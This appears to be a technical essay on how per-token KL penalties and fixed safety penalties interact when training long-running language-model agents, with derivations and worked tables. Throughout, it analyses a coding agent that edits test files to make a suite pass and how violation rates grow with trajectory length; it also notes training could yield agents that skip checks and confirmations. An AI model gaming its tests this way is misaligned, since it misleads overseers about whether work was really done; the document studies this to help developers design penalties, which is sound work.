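# Per-token KL penalties and fixed safety penalties in the training of long-running language-model agents

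## How the KL penalty and the safety penalty enter agent training

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It runs code, searches the web or edits files, reads the results, and continues until it gives a final answer. Developers train agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more probable. Because the reward seldom covers everything a developer cares about, developers often add restraints. One is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model at every generated token for departing from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Another is a fixed safety penalty, which the developer subtracts from the reward once if the agent does something forbidden.

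The total KL penalty can grow as tasks get longer because it is applied to each token (a word or a piece of one), while the safety penalty stays fixed. A chatbot's reply may run to a few hundred tokens, but a coding agent can write tens of thousands before it finishes.

### Trajectories, rewards and advantages

A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task. It consists of the tokens the agent generates and the observations the tools return. A turn is one stretch of the agent's text and the observation that follows it. T is the number of tokens the agent generates, and N is the number of turns.

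A coding agent might have to make a failing test suite pass without editing the test files. It reads the code, tries a change, runs the tests, reads the output, and tries again. None of these steps is graded, but at the end a checker runs the suite and returns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that make tens or hundreds of tool calls before receiving this single reward.

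To learn from the number, the algorithm compares it with the usual result, called the baseline. The advantage is the number minus the baseline. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the common method, in which the update multiplies the gradient of each sampled action's log-probability by that action's advantage. The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule for choosing actions, and for a language model each token is an action. The update makes a token more probable in that context if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

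PPO normally uses a learned estimate of future reward as its baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which instead uses the mean reward of a group of rollouts for the same prompt, 64 of them in that paper. GRPO subtracts this mean from each rollout's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the rollout receives the result as its advantage.

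Suppose four rollouts of the test-suite task earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so before the division each token of the two successes carries +0.5 and each token of the failures carries −0.5. If one success came from editing a test file and the developer subtracts 1 for that, its reward drops to 0 and the group mean drops to 0.25. All its tokens then carry −0.25, including any sensible debugging before the edit, and the tokens of the other success carry +0.75.

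### The objective

With both restraints in place, training tries to maximise

J = E[R − c·1(violation)] − β·KL(π ‖ ρ).

Here π is the trained model, ρ is the reference model, and R is the task reward. E is the average over tasks and over the trajectories that π produces. 1(violation) equals 1 if the trajectory contains the forbidden act and 0 if not, and c is the fixed safety penalty. KL(π ‖ ρ) is the total KL, the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole trajectories. The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Tao and colleagues write the agent objective in this form, with a KL term over entire rollouts but no separate c.

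The violation gain, g, which does not appear in the formula, is the extra task reward that a violation brings. For the coding agent, g is close to 1 when the agent cannot fix the bug honestly and close to 0 when it would have passed without the violation. Ignoring the KL term, a violation increases the agent's total reward whenever g exceeds c.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two next-token distributions is the sum, over all possible tokens a, of π(a)·log[π(a)/ρ(a)], where π is the trained model's distribution and ρ is the reference model's. It is zero when the distributions agree. Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, that it becomes large when the trained model gives substantial probability to something the reference model gives little. If the trained model gives a token probability 0.9 and the reference model gives it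 0.45, the log-ratio for that token is log 2, about 0.69 nats.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that a model that maximises reward alone ends up producing only the highest-reward sequences, however varied its outputs were before. With the KL term, the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference model, and β determines how much extra reward justifies a given departure from that model.

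### Why the charges on tokens add up

The total KL concerns whole trajectories, yet in practice developers compute it one token at a time. The chain rule of probability connects the two. Write aₜ for the t-th token the agent generates, hₜ for everything in its context before that token, and oₖ for the k-th observation. The probability of a trajectory τ under the trained model is

Pπ(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × Πₖ q(oₖ | everything before oₖ),

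where q stands for the environment: the file system, the search engine, the test runner. Put the reference model in the same environment and the first product changes from π to ρ, while the second stays exactly as it was. So the environment's factors cancel in the ratio, and taking logarithms leaves a sum:

log[Pπ(τ) / Pρ(τ)] = Σₜ log[π(aₜ | hₜ) / ρ(aₜ | hₜ)].

The total KL is the average of this quantity over trajectories that π produces. In any given context hₜ the token aₜ comes from π, so the average of its term is the KL between the two next-token distributions at that position, the per-token KL. Therefore

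KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T].

This is an exact identity. It holds for trajectories of any length, and also when T varies from one attempt to the next.

The sum excludes tool observations because the environment, not the policy, produces them. An agent that reads a 30,000-token log file and writes 500 tokens is penalized only for the 500. Tao and colleagues mask observations from the training loss for the same reason, so that only the agent's tokens contribute gradients. Observations still affect the penalty indirectly because they are part of the context hₜ. After an odd error message, for example, the two models can assign very different probabilities to the next token.

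Developers usually estimate the KL divergence from the sampled tokens rather than sum over the whole vocabulary at each position. Lambert's sample code scores the generated tokens under the trained model π and the reference model ρ, adds up the log-probabilities for each, and takes the difference. This estimate is unbiased but can be negative for a single trajectory. *DeepSeekMath* uses another unbiased estimator, ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1 for each sampled token, which is never negative.

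### Where the KL penalty came from

The KL penalty predates its use in chatbots. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a recurrent network that had learned melodies from data and used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. To preserve what it had learned, they kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised divergence from that copy. Their objective already summed this penalty over tokens.

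Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, using a reward model trained on human comparisons of texts. They included the KL term partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were meaningful. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different total KLs, so in some experiments a controller compared the measured KL with a target and raised or lowered β by at most 2% per step. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones, both 24 tokens long. For summaries of up to 75 tokens, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

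*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, also used a per-token KL penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. The penalty measured divergence from a model trained on human demonstrations. Each episode consisted of one prompt and one response. The demonstrations that contractors wrote for customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, which gives some idea of the length of the responses on which the penalty was developed.

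These systems used one of the two placements now in use for the KL penalty. With KL in the reward, the trainer subtracts the KL estimate from the reward before computing advantages. With KL in the loss, the trainer adds the estimate to the training loss and differentiates it directly, outside the advantage. Standard GRPO puts KL in the loss, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) highlights as a difference from PPO.

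### A different KL limits the size of each update

The same training runs also use a second KL divergence, and authors often give its coefficient the same letter, β. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026), for instance, presents a PPO-style objective as advantage minus β times the KL from the behaviour policy, which is the version of the model that generated the current batch of data. This term is meant to keep one update from changing the model too much.

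Schulman and colleagues compared a KL penalty with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one update. They tested both on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, the best adaptive KL penalty averaged 0.74, and the best fixed one averaged 0.72, and clipping became the usual form of PPO.

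Neither device keeps a model near its starting point. Both measure change from the old model, which the new one replaces after each update, so a long run can end far from where it began without ever taking a large step. The KL penalty to the reference model measures change from a fixed model instead. Ziegler and colleagues and the InstructGPT team both combined PPO with this penalty. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference model to the current policy between rounds of training, so the reference stays fixed only within each round.

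Lambert reports in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that the makers of GLM-5 and the Kimi models have dropped the KL to the reference model from their agent recipes, and that attention has turned to drift from the policy that generated the data. In TMax, a terminal-agent recipe he worked on, a small KL term made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, and the final recipe set β to 0. Other developers keep the term. Lambert notes that the open-instruct codebase includes it in the loss with a static β of 0.05. A tension between β and c can arise only when β is above zero.

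### Forms of the fixed safety penalty

Ziegler and colleagues also used a fixed penalty, though for punctuation rather than safety. They gave a continuation a reward of −1 if it lacked a full stop in the required place, however good the text was otherwise. The −1 replaced the reward, whereas c in the objective above is subtracted from it.

A developer can have the environment subtract the penalty c as soon as a violation occurs, such as when the agent saves a change to a test file, or subtract it from the final reward. The second option suits checks that need the complete record, such as comparing the test files before and after. If the trainer does not discount later rewards, both options give the same total reward and differ only in how far the penalty is from the tokens responsible. Under GRPO with a single final score, this difference disappears because all tokens in an episode share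 one advantage.

The environment can also subtract the safety penalty c and end the trajectory immediately. The agent then loses any task reward it would have gone on to earn, which makes the effective penalty larger than c. But it also avoids all further KL penalties, which reduces the effective penalty.

### A running example

For illustration, let β = 0.05 and c = 1, and let the per-token KL average 0.002 nats. This β is in the range that developers use (*DeepSeekMath* used 0.04), while the per-token KL is an assumption chosen to give round figures. The KL penalty then subtracts an average of 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001 reward units per generated token.

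| Tokens generated (T) | Total KL (nats) | KL charge | Safety penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 5 | 1 |

At 500 tokens, the safety penalty is twenty times the total KL penalty. The two are equal at 10,000 tokens, and at 50,000 the KL penalty is five times the safety penalty. A developer who tunes β and c on short tasks and then moves to long ones without changing either may unintentionally make safety a minor part of the objective.

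That worry still needs to be tested. It assumes that the average per-token KL stays constant as trajectories lengthen, which may not be true. If the trained model differs from the reference model at only a few decisions, such as which tool to call, the total KL could be about the same at 50,000 tokens as at 500. The average also varies widely between settings. Ziegler and colleagues targeted 10 nats over 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token, which is roughly two hundred times the figure here.

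The agent's incentive to violate a constraint depends on the difference in total KL penalty between trajectories, rather than on the size of either total. If the honest and violating trajectories both run to 50,000 tokens at the same average KL, each incurs a KL penalty of 5, so the penalties cancel and the choice still depends on g and c. But if editing the tests lets the agent finish in 20,000 tokens, its KL penalty falls by 3 reward units, three times the penalty for getting caught. Whether this reduction affects what the agent learns depends on where the KL term enters the update, how far back a late penalty reaches and how the algorithm scales rewards.

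There are four views on how to handle the two penalties. The first is that training should penalize the total KL, because it measures divergence between whole trajectories, and that developers who find the safety penalty c too small should raise it. The second is that the KL penalty should be divided by length, so that the balance between the penalties at 500 tokens still holds at 50,000. The third is that closeness to the reference model is itself a safety signal, provided the reference model behaves safely, and that a KL penalty that grows with length is useful. The fourth is that the KL coefficient β should be small or zero, and that safety should come from explicit rewards and penalties.

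## The case for pricing divergence over the whole trajectory

On the first view, the KL penalty should grow with the length of the trajectory, because the developer wants to limit total divergence from the reference model. The trained model has more chances to depart from the reference in a trajectory of 50,000 tokens than in one of 500, and if it departs at every token, its total divergence is larger.

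### Why the total and not the average

The view has roots in work on simulated robots. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) treats the reference policy as a prior over whole trajectories, describing how an agent tends to behave before it knows the task. The objective subtracts a KL term at every time step, which the paper describes as a trade-off between reward and closeness to the prior's distribution over trajectories.

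The total also has the advantage of being the same, by the chain rule, whether a developer divides the trajectory into tokens, sentences or turns. A per-token average depends on the tokenizer, and halves if the tokenizer splits the same text into twice as many tokens.

A small per-token divergence can add up to a large one over a whole trajectory. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies how a student model learns to imitate a teacher, and measures error by the KL between their distributions over whole trajectories. It notes that a cap on the log-ratio at each step allows a log-ratio H times as large over H steps. If each token can be up to 1% more probable than under the reference model, a 10,000-token trajectory can be up to about e¹⁰⁰ times more probable.

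The same paper warns against adding up local disagreements in the wrong contexts. Many distillation methods score a candidate model in contexts that earlier models reached. In a constructed example with two steps and two candidates, such methods have a constant probability of choosing the much worse candidate, because the good one disagrees with the teacher in a context it would almost never reach on its own. This supports weighting each context by how often the trained model reaches it, as the total KL does, but does not rule out dividing the total by length afterwards. Cohen and colleagues, who want the reference model to act as a safeguard, also advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

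### The distribution that maximises the objective

Write r(τ) for everything a trajectory earns apart from the KL penalty, so that r is R for an honest trajectory and R − c for a violating one. Suppose for the moment that training could choose any distribution P over trajectories. The best choice is

P*(τ) = Pρ(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Pρ is the reference model's distribution and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues derive this for complete texts, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a proof of a few lines. Start from the divergence of P from P* and substitute the definition of P*:

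KL(P ‖ P*) = KL(P ‖ Pρ) − E[r(τ)]/β + log Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[r(τ)] − β·KL(P ‖ Pρ) = β·log Z − β·KL(P ‖ P*).

The left side is the training objective J. On the right, β·log Z does not depend on P, and the divergence from P* is never negative and is zero only when P equals P*. So J reaches its maximum, β·log Z, only at P*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) adds the condition that Z must be finite, which holds whenever rewards have an upper limit, and notes that P* has the same form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution in physics.

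Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and P* as the posterior. Each unit of reward counts as 1/β nats of evidence for a trajectory, so the strength of the evidence depends on the trajectory's reward and not on its length in tokens.

Two consequences bear on the running example of the previous section. Taking logarithms in the definition of P* gives

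r(τ) − β·log[P*(τ)/Pρ(τ)] = β·log Z

for every trajectory τ. Once training has reached the optimum, all trajectories therefore come out equal after the KL penalty, whether they are long or short, honest or not. In the earlier example an agent saved 3 reward units of KL penalty by editing the tests and finishing early. A saving of that kind can exist only while the policy is away from its optimum.

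The second consequence is a ceiling on the total KL penalty. The reference model's KL penalty is zero, so the optimal policy's reward must exceed the reference model's by at least the policy's own KL penalty. With R between 0 and 1 and a fixed safety penalty of c = 1 applied at most once, r lies between −1 and 1, so the KL penalty at the optimum cannot exceed 2. The earlier table had a KL penalty of 5 at 50,000 tokens. A model with that penalty would score at most −4, while the reference model scores at least −1. At β = 0.05, the ceiling of 2 corresponds to 40 nats, or an average of 0.0008 nats per token over 50,000 tokens, well below the 0.002 that the table assumed. This allowance per token shrinks as the trajectory gets longer, which supporters of length averaging object to and supporters of the total regard as what a limit on the whole trajectory means.

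### When the environment is random

An agent chooses its own tokens but not the outputs of its tools, so it cannot produce every distribution over trajectories. In a deterministic environment, each context and action lead to only one possible observation, so some policy still produces P* exactly. In a random environment, P* usually requires lucky observations to occur more often, which no choice of tokens can achieve.

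Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, works out what goes wrong if one uses the formula anyway. It amounts to assuming that the agent has some control over the environment. One very good outcome then dominates the value of an action, even if bad outcomes are more likely, and the resulting policy seeks risk. Levine's correction is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and optimise the policy alone, working backwards from the last action. This gives the soft Bellman equations. In the notation of the previous section, where hₜ is the context before token aₜ, they are

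Q(hₜ, aₜ) = E[V(hₜ₊₁)], averaged over what the environment returns,

V(hₜ) = β · log Σₐ ρ(a | hₜ)·exp(Q(hₜ, a)/β),

π*(aₜ | hₜ) = ρ(aₜ | hₜ)·exp((Q(hₜ, aₜ) − V(hₜ))/β),

and for the final token Q is the reward r. Q is the value of taking an action, V is the value of being in a context, and both include the KL penalties still to come. The policy is again a reweighted reference model, but now the reweighting happens token by token and uses an ordinary average over the environment's responses. If the environment is deterministic, multiplying the last equation over all tokens gives back the formula for P*.

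The trajectory formula and the soft Bellman equations give different violation rates when inspections are random. Suppose that the reference model violates in 10% of its trajectories, that violations bring no extra reward, and that β = 0.25. A developer inspects a random half of all finished trajectories and subtracts c = 1 from the reward of any inspected trajectory that contains a violation. The trajectory formula gives a violation rate of 5.4% because it treats escaping inspection as something the agent can partly bring about. The soft Bellman equations apply the average penalty of 0.5 to each violation and give 1.5%. If the developer inspects every trajectory, both methods give 0.2%.

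*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives another reason to prefer the fixed-environment version. The number of samples needed to learn the risk-seeking policy grows exponentially with the horizon divided by β, while the number needed to learn the soft Bellman policy grows only polynomially.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same equations for language-model agents from an objective that sums the KL over turns. Its agents solve maths problems by writing code and reading the interpreter's output. Because the code determines that output, the trajectory formula is exact. It yields a training loss that compares the summed log-ratios of a preferred trajectory and a rejected one. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 46.1% to 51.2% on the MATH benchmark.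 This shows that the summed form can train a tool-using agent, but the tasks are much shorter than the ones at issue here, so the result is weak evidence about how the summed form behaves over thousands of turns.

Xiong and colleagues also calculate the error in a random environment. It is the sum, over all turns, of how much better or worse each observation was than the agent could expect. With probability at least 0.9, its size is at most four times the square root of the summed variances. If every turn adds a similar variance, the error grows with the square root of the number of turns. A conversation with a person or another model is a random environment, so the simple loss no longer leads to the optimal policy there.

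### The odds of a violation

In a deterministic environment, the trajectory formula gives the violation rate directly. Suppose that a violating trajectory earns g more task reward than an honest one before the developer subtracts c. Adding up P* over all violating trajectories, adding it up over all honest ones, and dividing, Z cancels:

odds of violation under π* = odds under ρ × exp((g − c)/β).

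The odds are the probability of at least one violation divided by the probability of none. T does not appear in the formula, so a longer trajectory can change the optimal violation rate only by changing how often the reference model violates or by changing g.

The same expression holds for any two sets of responses with a fixed reward gap. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply it to correct and incorrect answers and call the exponent a sharpness factor. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.001, the optimum multiplies the reference odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly 10⁴³⁴. They warn that practical updates may not reach this optimum, and their own runs support this. A run with an exponent of 200 ended at lower accuracy than runs with 2,000 and 5,000, although the optimum for 200 would already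 put almost no probability on wrong answers. How far training falls short of the optimum depends partly on where the KL term enters the update.

In practice g varies between trajectories. The exact formula then replaces exp(g/β) with the reference model's average of exp(R/β) over its violating trajectories, divided by the same average over its honest ones. The g implied by this ratio can differ greatly from the gap in average reward. Suppose the coding agent always passes when it edits the tests, and the reference model fixes the bug in 1% of its honest attempts. The gap in average reward is 0.99, but the implied g is 0.89 at β = 0.25 and only 0.23 at β = 0.05. With a small β the optimal policy concentrates on the rare honest successes, so cheating has little advantage if training finds those successes. If the reference model never succeeds honestly, g is 1 at every β.

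### What β does to safety training

Because β divides the difference between g and c, the effect of a larger β depends on which is bigger. The table below is for a reference model that commits a violation in 1% of its trajectories.

| β | Optimal violation rate with c = 1, g = 0 | Optimal violation rate with c = 0.5, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.02% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | about 2 in 100 billion | 99.6% |

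In the middle column, c exceeds g, so training makes the agent violate less often than the reference model. A larger β reduces that improvement. In the right-hand column, the developer has set c below g, so the net reward for a violation is positive and training pushes the agent towards it. A larger β then limits the increase in violations by keeping the agent close to a reference model that seldom violates. When c equals g, the optimal odds of a violation are the same as the reference model's, whatever β is.

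A developer who is confident that c exceeds g therefore has a safety reason to keep β small, but one who suspects that g exceeds c for some violations has a reason to keep it large. Both reasons may apply to the same agent, since g varies from task to task.

All this assumes a fixed reference model. If a recipe resets the reference between rounds, as iterative GRPO does, and each round reaches its optimum, k rounds multiply the original reference odds by exp(k(g − c)/β). Four rounds at β = 0.25 therefore end where a single round at β = 0.0625 would. Xiong and colleagues treat updating the reference at every iteration as a way to optimise the reward with no KL restraint at all. A developer who resets the reference is in effect using a smaller β than the one in the configuration file, which raises the odds further if g > c and lowers them further if g < c.

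### Where length returns

The reference model's violation rate usually depends on trajectory length, because an agent that takes 1,000 turns has more opportunities to do something forbidden than one that takes 10.

An agent trained never to commit a violation must have at least a certain KL divergence from the reference model. Dymetman proves that, of all the distributions that contain only valid outputs, the closest to the reference model is the reference model conditioned on validity. Here, that means removing the trajectories that contain violations and scaling up the rest in proportion. If the reference model avoids violations with probability A, each remaining trajectory becomes 1/A times as probable, so the total KL is log(1/A).

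Let h, without a subscript, be the chance that the reference model commits a violation on any one turn, and assume that turns are independent. Then A = (1 − h)ᴺ, and never violating costs

−N·log(1 − h) ≈ N·h nats.

The developer's penalty c stays the same while this cost rises in proportion to the number of turns. The odds formula becomes

odds under π* = [(1 − h)⁻ᴺ − 1] × exp((g − c)/β).

While N·h is well below 1, the bracket is close to N·h, so ten times as many turns give about ten times the violation rate. Once N·h passes 1, the bracket grows exponentially.

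The next table uses h = 0.001, β = 0.25, c = 1 and g = 0. Developers tend to use β values around 0.05, but the larger value makes the effect visible at plausible trajectory lengths. Under "single charge", the developer subtracts c once, however many violations a trajectory contains. Under "charge per violation", the developer subtracts c for each violation.

| Turns (N) | Reference model's violation rate | KL cost of never violating (nats) | Optimal rate, single charge | Optimal rate, charge per violation | Single charge c that holds the rate at 0.1% |
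|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.58 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.10 | 0.19% | 0.18% | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.86 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5.0 | 73% | 8.8% | 2.98 |

When the safety penalty c is applied at most once per trajectory, the agent's violation rate rises from negligible to 73% as trajectories lengthen to 5,000 turns, even though c, β and the reward for cheating (zero throughout) stay the same. At that length, never violating requires a divergence of 5 nats, which at β = 0.25 carries a KL penalty of 1.25 reward units. The penalty for violating is 1, so the objective penalises careful behaviour more than it penalises a violation.

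The two penalties are equal when N·h·β = c, where the optimal violation rate is about 50%. With these figures (β = 0.25), that happens at 4,000 turns. At β = 0.05, it happens near 20,000 turns, and the optimal rate at 5,000 turns is only about 3 in 10 million. In Bayesian terms, the fixed penalty amounts to c/β nats of evidence against violating, or 4 nats at β = 0.25 and 20 nats at β = 0.05. A long enough trajectory can outweigh either amount.

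If the reference model violates once in 1,000 turns, agents that make tens or hundreds of tool calls are well short of these lengths. But the crossover depends on the product N·h, so a reference model that violates once in 100 turns reaches it after 400 turns at β = 0.25 and after 2,000 at β = 0.05.

### One charge or many

A penalty applied only once per trajectory does not deter an agent from further violations after its first. Every way of continuing from that point includes the same −c, so exp(−c/β) multiplies all of them equally and cancels. The optimal policy for the rest of the trajectory is therefore the same as it would be with c = 0. The agent returns to the reference model's rate of one violation per 1,000 turns if further violations bring no gain, and exceeds that rate if they do.

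A long task also weakens the safety penalty's effect before any violation has occurred. The soft Bellman equations give the chance that an optimal agent with no violations so far commits one on the current turn. With one turn left, that chance is 0.0018%, about 55 times below the reference model's 0.1%. It rises to 0.005% with 1,000 turns left and 0.074% with 5,000 left. The agent is most likely to violate at the start because avoiding violations to the end would add more KL penalty than the safety penalty it avoids.

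Penalizing every violation removes both effects. The weight of a trajectory with k violations then contains exp(−kc/β), which splits into a separate factor for each turn. The optimal agent therefore has the same 0.0018% chance of a violation on every turn, regardless of how long the task is or what the agent has done before. Over 5,000 turns, about 9% of trajectories contain a violation, compared with 73% under a single penalty per trajectory. The average number of violations falls by a larger factor, from 3.7 to 0.09, compared with five for the reference model.

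To penalize each violation separately, a developer needs a checker that can count violations. Comparing the test files before and after a run shows that the agent changed them, but not how many times. Someone must also decide whether editing three files in one command is one violation or three.

Ending the trajectory at the first violation removes the need to count violations. Suppose honest trajectories earn a task reward of 1 and an agent stopped for a violation earns none. Then g is −1, and at 5,000 turns the optimal violation rate falls from 73% to 4.7%, and a second violation is impossible. Here the threat of losing the task reward deters violations as much as c does, but it has no effect on tasks the agent expects to fail anyway.

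### What the figures assume

The calculation assumes independent turns, a constant h, a deterministic environment and a checker that misses nothing. Determinism matters least here, because random tool outputs don't change the figures unless they affect the chance of a violation or the task reward.

The assumption that turns are independent matters much more. A model may settle on a plan in its first few turns, and that plan may determine whether it ever does anything forbidden. Suppose only 5% of the reference model's plans lead to violations. Then at least 95% of its trajectories are clean at any length, never violating requires a divergence of at most 0.05 nats from the reference model, and the optimal violation rate with a single charge stays below 0.1% even after a million turns. The steep growth in the table occurs only if every turn brings a new, independent chance of violation. Real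 agents presumably fall between the two cases, and a developer can find out where by running the reference model on tasks of different lengths and plotting the share of trajectories with a violation.

The calculation also describes only the exact optimum, and a policy can score almost as well while violating far more often. By the identity in the derivation above, a policy that scores ε below the maximum has a total KL of ε/β from the optimal distribution. Liu states the same relation for random environments. At β = 0.25, a shortfall of 0.1 reward units allows 0.4 nats. In the 10-turn case, that allows a violation rate of nearly 8%, compared with 0.02% at the optimum. A developer therefore cannot infer the violation rate from a high score and has to measure it in the trained model.

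### Raising the penalty

A developer who sees violations increase with length could lower β or raise c. Lowering β strengthens every reward, including the reward for violations that gain more than c. Raising c changes the weight of only the violating trajectories, so supporters of the total prefer that change.

The last column of the table gives the amounts for g = 0. Going from 10 turns to 5,000, a developer with a single charge has to raise c from 0.58 to 2.98 to keep violations at 0.1%. If violations also bring a gain, c must be larger by g, so a gain of 1 means 1.58 and 3.98. In general the necessary charge is

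c = g + β·log(reference odds / target odds).

In this example, each tenfold increase in length adds between 0.58 and 0.70 to c, up to about 1,000 turns. Beyond that, if the penalty is applied only once, c has to grow linearly, by β·h = 0.00025 reward units per turn, and reaches about 14.2 at 50,000 turns. If the penalty is applied to every violation, c still grows only with the logarithm of the length, and about 2.7 is enough at 50,000 turns.

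## The case for averaging the KL penalty over length

A developer can stop the KL penalty from growing with trajectory length instead of raising c for longer trajectories. The second view is that the trainer should divide each trajectory's total KL by its number of tokens, T, and penalise the average. An agent that departs from the reference model by 0.002 nats per token then incurs the same penalty whether it writes 500 tokens or 50,000.

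### How length changes the strength of the penalty

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) states the argument as a one-line lemma. For any trajectory, the sum of the per-token KLs equals the length T times their mean, so a summed penalty with coefficient β is the same as an averaged penalty with coefficient β·T. Averaging removes this dependence on length, which, according to the paper, should make a single β usable across more models and datasets.

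The paper's experiments do not test that expectation directly, because no run used a summed penalty. They train models of 3 and 4 billion parameters to answer questions in languages such as Thai and Korean from English passages. The KL term, averaged over each answer, keeps the small model close to a larger frozen teacher rather than to its own starting point. Over four combinations of model and dataset, the composite score averaged 77.8 with the KL term and 75.6 without it. On one combination, β values from 0.002 to 0.02 worked well, while 0.2 kept the model too close to the teacher. The paper then used 0.02 for both models and every dataset, which fits the claim about easier tuning, though a summed penalty might have done equally well. Answers were at most 2,048 tokens long, each result comes from a single random seed, and the reward separately discouraged answers of more than 3,500 characters.

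*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives tokenization as a reason for dividing by length, since a rare word that the tokenizer splits into several pieces can receive a higher total penalty. The chain rule weakens this argument, because after the first piece of a rare word, both models usually give the remaining pieces a probability near 1, so those pieces add almost nothing to the total penalty.

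The fixed safety penalty provides a better reason to average. If all trajectories have the same length T, averaging the KL penalty is equivalent to summing it with a coefficient proportional to 1/T. In the earlier example with β = 0.25, the optimal violation rate reached 73% at 5,000 turns because never violating required 5 nats of KL, a penalty of 1.25 reward units. If the developer instead averages the KL over length, with a coefficient that gives the same penalty at 100 turns, the effective β at 5,000 turns is 0.005. The penalty for 5 nats is then only 0.025 reward units, the same as the penalty for never violating at 100 turns. The optimal violation rate is practically zero, and the developer doesn't need to raise c.

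### A summed penalty as a charge for writing more

Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, argue that a summed penalty can keep a model from learning to reason at length. They trained models with PPO and subtracted the KL estimate from the reward at every token. Because the KL at each position is never negative, additional tokens can only lower the expected reward unless they improve the answer. To compensate, they added an exploration reward with a weight of 0.2, against 0.8 for correctness. In its simplest form, the exploration reward is −C/T, where C is a positive constant and T is the number of tokens in the response.

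This compensation fades as responses get longer, while the KL penalty keeps growing. If C were 500, the weighted exploration reward would rise from −0.2 at 500 tokens to −0.1 at 1,000, and it could never exceed zero. At the running example's KL penalty of 0.0001 reward units per token, every token after the first 1,000 or so would add more to the KL penalty than to the exploration reward. For an agent writing 50,000 tokens, the exploration reward would offset almost none of the KL penalty.

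Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to maths problems grew longer during training only with the exploration reward. With that reward, the model also began to verify its work and backtrack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's maths answers grew longer without the reward, though its code did not. The KL penalty therefore does not always prevent longer reasoning, and because every run included it, how much it contributed to the Llama result is unknown. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) had earlier tried a high KL coefficient to stop PPO from lengthening a chatbot's answers, but they still became longer than those of the model before reinforcement learning.

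A per-token KL penalty is most likely to discourage an agent from producing tokens that earn little task reward. At 0.0001 reward units per token, a 2,000-token review of a finished patch adds 0.2 to the penalty, so it increases expected total reward only if it raises the chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points. Asking the user to confirm a deletion might take 50 tokens and add only 0.005 to the penalty, but the checker may give no reward for asking. Training could therefore produce an agent that checks less, asks for fewer confirmations and stops sooner, although the developer wanted none of these changes.

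Explicit length penalties can have side effects in chatbots. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward model's score for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Runs without the penalty showed neither problem. The penalty did not change multiple-choice accuracy. The comparison with a KL penalty is loose, because a length penalty applies to every token and a KL penalty applies only where the model departs from the reference model.

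### Why length costs nothing at the optimum

An agent can generate more tokens without adding KL, because it can return at any point to the reference model's next-token distribution, and its per-token KL is zero for as long as it stays there. For the same reason, the value V(h) of a context in the soft Bellman equations is never lower than the average reward the reference model would get from there. An optimal agent therefore incurs further KL only where departing from the reference model increases expected reward enough to offset the penalty.

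The formula for P* leads to the same conclusion, since it does not contain T. If a short trajectory and a long one earn the same reward, the optimal policy samples them in the same proportion as the reference model.

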